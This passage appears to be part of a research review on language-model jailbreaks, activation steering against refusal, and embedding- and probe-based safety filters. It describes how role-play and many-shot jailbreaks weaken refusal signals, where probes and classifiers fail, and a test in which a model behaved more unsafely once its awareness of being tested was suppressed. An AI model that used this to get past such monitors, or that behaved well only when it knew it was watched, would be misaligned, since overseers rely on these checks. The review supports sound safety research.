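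The jailbreaks lowered the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803, while the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 5% to 27%. Among the jailbroken harmful requests, successful ones tended to have lower harmfulness scores: a successful request scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time.

This seems to conflict with the weak link that Ball and colleagues found, but they measured how far the score fell. When Luo and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks by the size of the fall, the AUROC was 0.421, not far from chance. A request's final score predicted success better than the size of the fall did, perhaps because some requests start closer to the edge of the refusal region. The result depends on only 27 successes and on automated judges that often disagreed. It was similar in a Qwen model with 10 successes, but the score did not predict success in a Mistral model that already answered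 most plain harmful requests.

#### Harm at the request, refusal at the reply

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined where in the text the signal weakens. They tested role-play jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and form, and put both into the same role-play. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels much of the effect of the role-play text. The jailbreak vectors lacked this control.

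They call this difference the contrast, and measure how much of it remains in the role-play:

share kept = (role-play contrast · plain contrast) / (plain contrast · plain contrast)

If the plain contrast is (4, 0) and the role-play contrast is (1, 2), the share kept is (1 × 4 + 2 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 0.25.

Three models both refused and answered often enough under role-play to compare the two outcomes. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the request's tokens kept 75% to 80% of the contrast between the models' representations of harmful and harmless requests, but the tokens that introduce the reply kept only 9% to 14%. When the models still refused despite the role-play, the tokens that introduce the reply kept 26% to 30%. These tokens had still lost most of the contrast, so that loss alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

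For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which may have affected the comparison. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues then shifted the activations at the start of the reply towards their average when one part of the role-play was left out. This generally increased refusal of harmful requests, which supports the view that activations at that position affect whether the model refuses. But in one set of tests it also increased refusal of matching harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Shifting activations to restore refusal may therefore do more than undo the jailbreak, and the same concern applies to the transfer results of Ball and colleagues.

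### Evidence for more than one mechanism

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that jailbreaks suppress some attention heads and leave others active. They studied only harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when a jailbreak was used. About 10,000 attempts yielded 378 such pairs of prompts for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers, the heads' average absolute activation along the refusal direction was still 56% of its normal level in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3.

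The remaining signal was strong enough to be useful. On a set of jailbreak prompts, a detector that reads such signals in a Qwen 7B model scored 0.907 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.483 for the model's own refusals. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also found consistent signals of jailbreaks inside models from several families. Detectors like these may partly respond to the unusual text of a jailbreak, so their success is weaker evidence about how the jailbreak works.

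*HARC* (2026) reports that three jailbreaks affected the model's refusal and harmfulness signals differently while it read the prompt. A role-play jailbreak weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. A jailbreak that another model wrote and refined weakened the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal became active. A third, which disguised the request as computer code, weakened both. With the first two, both signals returned strongly during the reply, but the paper interprets this as too late to change the reply's course. The first two patterns suggest that neither signal alone accounts for every jailbreak.

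The broadest evidence against a single mechanism comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024). They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on five open models to predict which would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods they had seen in training, and more than 80% in three of the models. Average accuracy was typically below 70% on a method left out of training, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training.

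These results are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues because the two groups asked different questions. A jailbreak vector captures how a jailbroken request differs from a plain one, while the probes had to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. A shift shared by all jailbreaks would not help the probes do this. Similarly, plots in *TERM* (2026) show different kinds of jailbreak spread over several regions of Llama 3.1 8B's activation space, but points in different regions may still have moved in a common direction.

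### Which models the evidence covers

Ball and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters. The 2026 studies extend the findings on harmfulness to newer model families, but their main experiments also use small models. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on closed commercial models.

The closest replication of the transfer result uses a model that takes images as well as text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) computed a direction from jailbreaks for one category of harm, such as privacy violations, and used it to make jailbreaks for four other categories succeed less often. This tests transfer between categories of harm more than between types of jailbreak, and the model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is from 2023.

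A study of 20 open models gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms in other models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a prompt that jailbreaks one model is more likely to work on another if the two represent text similarly. Training one model on another's answers to harmless instructions made their representations more alike, and the trained model then became vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

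### How a jailbreak differs from direct steering

Jailbreaks and steering both move activations in the same space, and Ball and colleagues found that each could partly replace the other. Subtracting a jailbreak vector restored refusal even with the jailbreak text still in the prompt. Adding a jailbreak vector when the prompt was a harmful request without a jailbreak led the models to comply far more often than adding a random vector did.

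A jailbreak prompt can shift a model's internal representations only in ways that some text can produce, whereas someone steering the model directly can choose any direction and strength. The prompt also changes what the model is being asked to do. A role-play prompt, for example, changes the style and content of the reply as well as the chance of refusal.

A jailbreak also shifts activations differently from token to token, while a steering vector is often the same at every token. Yin and colleagues found that the words of the harmful request had similar effects on both kinds of attention head, while the added jailbreak text strongly suppressed one kind and activated the other. The position of the added text also matters, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Text placed before a request can change how the model represents it, but text placed after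 leaves the activations at the request's tokens unchanged. Any signal of harm there remains, and the jailbreak can work only through the tokens that follow the request.

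## Whether a prompt can do what steering does

When steering makes a model answer a request it would have refused, it follows that some prompt could do the same only if prompts and steering vectors can produce the same changes. Three groups of researchers have given different answers about whether they can. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering and examples in a prompt as two ways of changing the same probability. Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as a kind of steering that acts more strongly on some tokens than on others. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a prompt can almost never reproduce a steered activation exactly. These results sound contradictory but can all be true, because the first group compares the probabilities of answers and the other two compare activations.

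### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, to a concept such as a persona. Before the model reads any examples, it has some prior probability of answering in line with the persona. Each example in the prompt of someone answering that way counts as evidence for the persona and raises the probability. Steering along the persona's direction changes the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

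The account is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.6. Even odds have log-odds of 0. On this scale the effects add up:

log-odds = prior + evidence from examples + effect of steering

Suppose a chat model answers questions about music like an opera lover 1% of the time. Suppose also that putting a few sample answers from an opera lover in the prompt adds 3 to the log-odds of answering this way, and that a steering vector adds 2.

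| Examples | Steering | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −4.6 | 1% |
| None | +2 | −2.6 | 7% |
| +3 | None | −1.6 | 17% |
| +3 | +2 | +0.4 | 60% |

The same steering adds 6 percentage points without the examples and 43 points with them. If refusal behaves this way, that would help explain why Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal did little harm on plain harmful requests but much more when jailbreaks were added.

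Evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues model it as a constant times the number of examples raised to a power below 1. If the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples, 9 examples provide the 3 units in the table. Without steering, the opera lover's answers become more likely than not after 22 examples, because 22 is the smallest whole number whose square root exceeds 4.6. With steering, they do so after 7. The probability changes quickly around that point, so a small increase in steering or a few more examples can change most of the model's answers.

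To test the formula, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. Each question asked whether the model would say a certain statement. The researchers combined 29 steering strengths with 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts for each combination. For each persona, they fitted four numbers to these averages: the prior, the effect of steering, and two that set how fast evidence accumulates.

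They then repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. Across the five personas, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona's answers more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave nearly the same overall correlations, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

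These correlations are impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the strengths left out lay between those used for fitting. With many examples, the probabilities also levelled off near 100%, and a formula that gets those long flat stretches right will have a high correlation even if it is less accurate elsewhere. Averaging over 100 prompts removes the differences between them, so the formula describes a typical prompt and may be wrong about a particular one.

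The main tests were also narrow, because the answer depended on a single "Yes" or "No" token, whereas a refusal in ordinary use spans a whole reply. The formula also worked on a task with three labels (a correlation of 0.96) and less well on traits the model already tended to show (0.87). Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the formula could predict how many examples a jailbreak needs, but they didn't measure refusals of harmful requests.

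The formula stops working when steering is too strong. Past a threshold that varied between personas, the probability moved back towards 50%, even after a long series of examples. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. Within the range where the formula works, examples and steering can have the same effect on the answer's probability without necessarily producing the same activations. In one exploratory test, the researchers computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. After the first example, the vector suddenly became less similar to the original, and it steered the model less when scaled to the same length. The researchers call this weaker effect counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

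### A prompt as uneven steering

Heyman and Vandeputte directly measure how a prompt changes a model's activations. They take a reply that a model wrote under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and run the model on that reply twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without. Subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it gives the instruction's effect at each token. Adding these differences to the run without the instruction would reproduce the run with it, so any prompt can be written as steering, provided the steering can differ at each token.

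Steering that adds one vector at every token can match a prompt only if the prompt's effect is constant in direction and size, but the measurements show that the size varies. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to flatter had its strongest effects at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering.

The researchers therefore kept the single direction and let the strength vary. Their model calculates the strength from the token's own activation:

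strength = the larger of 0 and (w · activation + b)

new activation = activation + coefficient × strength × direction

Suppose w is (1, 0), b is −1, the direction is (0, 1) and the coefficient is 1. A token with activation (3, 1) gets a strength of 2, so its activation becomes (3, 3). For a token with activation (0.5, 2), the sum is −0.5, so the strength is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Heyman and Vandeputte trained w, b and the direction to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the instruction had produced, using only replies in which the instruction had worked. One version steers at a single layer and another at every layer.

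They tested these versions by steering three models to be evil, flattering or prone to making things up. A judge model rated how strongly the replies showed the trait, and they compared the methods at equal levels of coherence. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering at one layer with a difference in means scored 46.1 out of 100. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 79.3, and the version with varying strength scored 91.1. About three quarters of the improvement came from training the vector, and the rest came from varying its strength.

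The version that steers at every layer scored slightly higher than the written instructions in two models and clearly higher in the third (83.9 against 71.6). But constant vectors trained for every layer did almost as well, and in Llama 3.2 3B they did better. This is surprising if uneven strength is essential to how prompts work.

The activations suggest a reason. The researchers measured how far each method's effect was from the prompt's, on a scale where 1 is the error from not steering. Single-layer steering had an error above 1 at the layer where it was applied, so its effect was further from the prompt's than no steering would have been. In later layers the error fell below 1, which means the steering had come to resemble the prompt more than no steering did. Single-layer steering pushes all tokens equally, but the later layers seem to shift its effect towards the tokens that an instruction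 would have changed most.

The version for every layer came closest. From layer 10 onwards, it produced activations closer to those from the original instruction than a paraphrase of that instruction did. This is good evidence that steering can closely imitate a prompt, at least when the trait is simple and researchers train the steering to do so.

The method was less successful with instructions about format. In a test of four models, steering trained to match the prompt's activations led them to follow 48.8% to 71.3% of the instructions, depending on the model, compared with 61.8% to 85.7% when the instructions were written in the prompt. Five of the 12 types of instruction contain a detail such as the number of sections to write, and a single direction for "use sections" can't specify whether to write two or five. For several types, training hardly reduced the mismatch in activations.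 Vectors trained only to produce the right replies often worked better, but they no longer imitate the prompt.

Combining a written instruction with steering worked better than the instruction alone. In Phi-3-mini, for example, one version raised the success rate from 72.5% to 89.8% but made replies slightly less coherent. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' claim that the effects of the two add together, though it doesn't test their formula.

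All of this concerns whether steering can copy a prompt's effects, and none of the tests involved refusal. Whether a prompt can copy the effects of steering is a harder question, because a prompt can shift activations only in ways that some text can produce.

### Why a prompt almost never matches exactly

Mishra and colleagues build on a theorem about ordinary prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, so exceptions are possible but have zero probability. The researchers also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no exceptions.

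A mapping is surjective if it reaches every point in the target space. Mishra and colleagues ask whether prompts reach the points that steering produces, and they base their answer on counting the possible prompts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and reads at most three tokens, so that there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible prompts. At a given layer, each prompt puts its last token at one point in activation space, so prompts can reach at most 14 points. Steering adds a vector to one of these points. If the vector is chosen at random, the result has no chance of landing exactly on another of them.

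A real model can have a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and accepts long prompts, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Even with no limit on length, the prompts would be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activation space is continuous, so the countable set of points that prompts can reach leaves nearly all of it empty.

The counting argument isn't enough on its own, because people compute steering vectors from the model's own activations instead of picking them at random. Adding a vector computed this way can produce exactly the activation that some prompt gives. For example, if one prompt gives the activation (4, 5) and another gives (1, 1), their difference is (3, 4), and adding it to (1, 1) gives (4, 5). The theorem for difference-in-means vectors therefore requires at least two prompts on each side of the subtraction, so that the averages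 don't reproduce one prompt's activation.

The proof for these vectors treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. Standard transformers are built from very smooth functions, called real-analytic, so this distance is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, as *x*² − 1 is zero at just two points on a line. Finding one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero therefore rules out the first case, and the researchers construct one by hand. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of falling in the thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't move a model into such a set.

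Another theorem covers the case where someone deliberately chooses a steering vector to make a steered activation match one produced by a prompt. The activations can match at one token, but they almost surely differ again at the next. For a prompt to reproduce the effect of steering throughout a reply, the activations would have to coincide anew at every token.

The proof assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrast set, but chat prompts usually share the markers around the user's turn. The result probably holds anyway, because a token that appears in the same place in both sets tends to cancel out in the subtraction. The theorems also treat activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, as one way different prompts could produce identical activations. Mishra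 and colleagues don't cover quantisation in their theorems, but their experiment with a model quantised to 4 bits gave similar results.

#### Searching for a matching prompt

No one can test every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tried two searches on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used ten prompts for each of two vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an evil persona.

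The first search used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token in every case when the activations were steered. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token at each position, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, and the model gave its unsteered reply to the result. Stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to those of any other token.

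Finding a matching prompt with this search was bound to be hard. The first token has nothing before it, so its activation can take only one value for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers steered every token, including the first, and the search stops as soon as one fails to match. It also considers only prompts of the original length, but a longer prompt might come close to matching at the later tokens, just before the model begins its reply.

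The second search allowed longer prompts. The researchers used a known type of jailbreak, placing up to 64 example exchanges before a harmful request, and measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as the researchers added them, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64. In the other two models, the distance rose only a little. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering reach a similar result by different means.

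The total distance, however, includes every effect of the added text, not only its effect on refusal. Suppose only the second coordinate affects refusal. A request has the activation (2, 1), steering moves it to (2, −1), and a jailbreak moves it to (7, −1). The jailbreak and the steering have the same effect on refusal, but the jailbreak's activation is 5 away from the steered one, while the original is only 2 away. Jailbreak vectors have the same problem. Measuring the distance along the refusal and harmfulness directions would have been more informative.

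### Exact matches, near matches and equal answers

The theorem concerns exact matches between activations, a standard so strict that even two nearly identical prompts almost surely fail to meet it. By the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, adding a full stop to a request almost surely changes its activations, but the model can still give the same answer. The absence of an exact match therefore can't show, by itself, that steering makes a model do something no prompt could make it do.

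A prompt might also produce an activation close to a steered one without matching it exactly, a possibility Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. A near match could have the same practical effect as an exact one, because a model's output usually changes little when its activations change very little.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) offers some evidence about near matches from harmless tasks. A Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Correct examples in the prompt normally show a model what to do, but the researchers shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, then used steering to restore the right behaviour. If steering recreates the activation that correct examples produce, copying that activation into the shuffled run should also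 work, and so should a steering vector no larger than the difference between the two runs' activations.

Neither did. Copying the activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the benefit of copying it at that layer and all later ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In these cases, the steered activations were far from those a good prompt produces, although the answers were often the same.

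The result may not carry over to refusal. Shih and colleagues studied only two model-task combinations, chosen because steering worked well there. Steering against refusal may also need a much smaller change to the activations. Mishra and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector with a coefficient of −1, which by their definition moves an activation by only the average difference between the two sets of prompts.

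Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows more precisely how different changes can produce the same answer. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a value of 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves. They located the model's internal record of this value and reversed it without changing the written text. In 80% of the test cases, the model then applied the next move to the reversed value. Comparable changes elsewhere in the activation had this effect about 2% of the time.

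A steering vector for the same task produced the intended next value in 64.3% of new cases, but this doesn't show that it worked the same way as the direct edit. Its cosine similarity with the direct edit was only about 0.25, and most of the vector lay outside the part of the activation that held the record. Later layers may have turned its effect into a change to the record, or it may have influenced the answer in another way.

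Mishra and colleagues also showed Llama 3.2 1B a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Copying text from the prompt is a trivial case, but it shows that activations can differ without changing the reply.

This bears on their argument against the Bayesian account, that steering can't be equivalent to giving examples because it can produce activations that no series of examples would. This is a fair objection to any claim that the two work the same way inside the model. But the formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicts the probability of an answer, and many different activations can give the same probability. To refute the formula, researchers would have to find answers whose probability doesn't follow the sum of the two effects within the range where the formula should hold.

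The uneven effects that Heyman and Vandeputte measured are compatible with the theorem too. Their best steering was closer to a prompt than a paraphrase of that prompt was, but it was never identical. They also trained the steering to approximate the activations of a real prompt. A vector chosen only because it suppresses refusal isn't trained to match any prompt, and possibly no prompt produces similar activations.

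### Hosted and open-weight models

For safety, the most important question is whether a model that is easy to steer away from refusal is also easy to jailbreak with text. Mishra and colleagues tested seven models on 572 harmful requests, using refusal steering and one simple prompt attack. One model was a version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered.

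| Model | Plain request | Prompt attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

In five of the models, the two attacks had nearly the same success rate, so someone could have correctly predicted from the steering results that a prompt attack would succeed. The same prediction would have been badly wrong for the adversarially trained model, which refused every request under the prompt attack but only 9% under steering.

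The figures are rough because the researchers scored the replies by phrase matching, which tends to overstate success. That may be why some unmodified models appear to answer 40% or more of the plain requests, and some of the 91% could be incoherent or useless replies. The 0% comes from a single simple attack, so it doesn't show that the model would withstand a more elaborate jailbreak.

Even so, the gap between 0% and 91% is large enough to matter. Users of a hosted model who can only send text can't steer it, so the steering figure doesn't measure what they can make it do. A developer has to test the model with prompts, including jailbreaks, to estimate that risk. If the developer publishes the weights, the steering figure is the relevant one, and good results against prompts offer little reassurance. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report the two kinds of result separately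 instead of combining them into one measure of how easy a model is to jailbreak.

The theorem does not protect a hosted model from jailbreaks. It rules out a prompt that exactly reproduces a steered activation, but a jailbreak can get the same harmful answer by changing the activations in a different way. For the same reason, a model that resisted every known steering vector could still be vulnerable to a prompt.

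Steering can still be a useful test for a hosted model if the developer treats it as a test of the model's internal workings. Mishra and colleagues mention such a case at Anthropic, where Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe replies in standard safety tests. When testers used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. The increase suggests that some of the good results depended on the model recognising the tests, which tests with ordinary prompts might have missed. The 8% isn't an estimate of how often users would see unsafe behaviour, because they can't apply the steering vector.

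A provider that lets users steer a hosted model, as Goodfire did, should test the model with every kind of steering it offers, both alone and combined with jailbreaks. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of examples and steering add up for personas. If the same is true for refusal, a vector and a prompt that each seem harmless alone could together make the model stop refusing.

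## How safety checks that read embeddings work and fail

Jailbreaks and steering can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so developers add further checks for such requests. Many of these are semantic safety checks, which classify a text using a vector that represents its meaning. Some get the vector from a separate embedding model, while others use a probe on the main model's activations. Both methods need much less computation than running a second large language model on every request, but they can score very well on test data and then fail on a new kind of text.

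### Filters that use a separate embedding model

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that screens each prompt before it reaches the main model. The filter first finds and decodes any encoded text, which otherwise looks harmless to the embedding model. The embedding model, which has only 33 million parameters, computes a vector of 384 numbers for each token, averages these vectors into one sentence embedding, and scales the result to length 1. A classifier then uses the embedding to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the filter blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

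The simplest of the seven classifiers they tried computes a score as a linear probe does and converts it with this formula:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

A prompt with a score of −0.8 has a probability of 0.31, so the filter blocks it. One with a score of −1.5 has a probability of 0.18 and passes. Setting the threshold below one half catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones.

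In tests, the filter caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 37.6 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. It also runs on the developer's own hardware, so no prompts go to an outside moderation service.

Other filters compare a prompt with stored examples. *OneShield* (2025) describes how NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for setting rules for chatbots, embeds a prompt and finds the nearest stored vectors for typical user messages. *Rapid Response* (2024) includes a filter that finds the five known jailbreaks most similar to a prompt and gives them to Llama Guard 2 as examples. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares prompts with prototypes, which are representative points in embedding space. Its method used 65.9% to 75.0% fewer labelled examples than a classifier with the same embedding model.

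All of these filters need updating as jailbreaks change. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) combined embeddings from a document-search model with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The resulting detector outperformed most publicly available ones, and retraining it takes little compute because the embedding model stays fixed. According to the paper, only use in production can show how well such a filter performs over time.

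### Probes as monitors at Google and Anthropic

A probe needs no embedding model, because the main model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations for every token at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and combine them into a single score for the prompt. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

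The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on short prompts kept out of training. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. Suppose one threshold misses 10% of attacks and flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts, while another misses 5% and flags 1.5%. Their weighted errors are (5 × 10 + 50 × 0.5) / 55 = 1.4% and (5 × 5 + 50 × 1.5) / 55 = 1.8%, so the first is better by this measure although it misses twice as many attacks.

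The best probes had about the same overall error as Gemini models prompted to classify requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the two in a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

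Anthropic has moved in the same direction. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) were separate language models. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a linear probe in front. It reads activations from all layers of the main model while the model writes its reply, and it smooths the scores over successive tokens so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two results:

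final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe itself adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

The system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The paper contrasts this with the 0.38% from 2025, but in its own comparison the previous generation refused only 0.073%. Computation fell by a larger proportion, to 3.5% of what the previous generation used.

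The evidence that the system is also harder to jailbreak is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and found one serious vulnerability. They found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier cascade without a probe. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could easily be chance.

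### Base rates and thresholds

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a check flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. Catching every harmful request would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce the false alarms to about 50, so roughly 1 flag in 6 would be right.

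Published precision figures can be misleading because precision depends on how common malicious prompts are in the test set. The best classifier in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) had a precision of 0.867, meaning that 86.7% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. Its precision would be much lower in traffic where malicious prompts are rare.

A cascade helps because a higher share of the requests reaching the second check are harmful. If the second check in the example has the same error rates as the first, about 9 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain flagged, so nearly half of the final flags are right. This assumes that the second check is just as accurate on requests the first got wrong. Similar checks tend to make the same mistakes, but Cunningham and colleagues found that scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated between a probe and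 a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the better of the two classifiers also stopped more attacks than combining the classifiers.

AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, is a poor guide to performance at such low false-alarm rates. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that combined activations with features of the text to detect high-stakes requests. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64.2% of these requests at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. Another monitor predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in data the agent had retrieved. Its AUROC was 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold, though Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

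A check's false-alarm rate can also change between calibration and use. In the same agent test, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Calibrating on enough harmless examples can help. If a check's true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 59 independent harmless cases would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 such cases, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. By the same formula, a rate below 1% requires 299. This confidence holds only if later traffic resembles the calibration cases.

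The count also depends on whether the developer treats each run of the check or each whole task as one case. If a check has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs, and it runs ten times independently during a harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

### Topic, wording and intent

An embedding filter works best when harmful texts lie close together and far from harmless ones. But embedding models mostly group texts by topic, and people discuss the same topic with different intentions. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, for burglary, fraud and harmful intent. A known harmful question about burglary is (4, 0, 1), and a homeowner's question about preventing burglary is (4, 0, −1). Their cosine similarity is 15/17, or 0.88. A harmful question about fraud, (0, 4, 1), has a cosine similarity to the known question of only 1/17, or 0.06.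 A filter that flags texts similar to the known question would therefore flag the homeowner's question but miss the one about fraud.

Real embeddings have the same weakness with negation. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) tested models that embed users' requests by intent. The models placed a sentence that rejected an intent closer to that intent than a sentence that implied it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also found that, with most general-purpose embeddings, a sentence and its negation came out too similar.

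Checks that compare wording have a related problem. A rewritten instruction can share few words with the original and still work, while an honest summary can repeat many of the original's words. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) evaluates a guardrail that measures the similarity of AI agents' texts to detect malicious instructions passed between them. With a calibrated threshold, the guardrail caught one working instruction and flagged 15 legitimate replies.

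Topic is useful when the developer wants to check for it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) trained embedding models to detect prompts unrelated to a chatbot's purpose, and the best had an AUROC of 0.92 on JailbreakBench. The test paired each prompt with a randomly chosen specialised purpose, so most harmful prompts were also off topic. A harmful chemistry question sent to a chemistry tutor would be harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a topic check only as a first stage, in which a fast classifier finds content about biology and passes it to a classifier that uses more compute.

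#### Probes and superficial cues

A model's activations may contain context that a separate embedding model misses, but a probe that reads them can still learn superficial cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but they often failed on other datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar datasets but detected only 0.5% of harmful prompts in HarmBench, another public test set.

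To test what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same requests, the probes classified at least 82.7% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words. A simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, so those datasets were a weak test of whether a probe detects harm.

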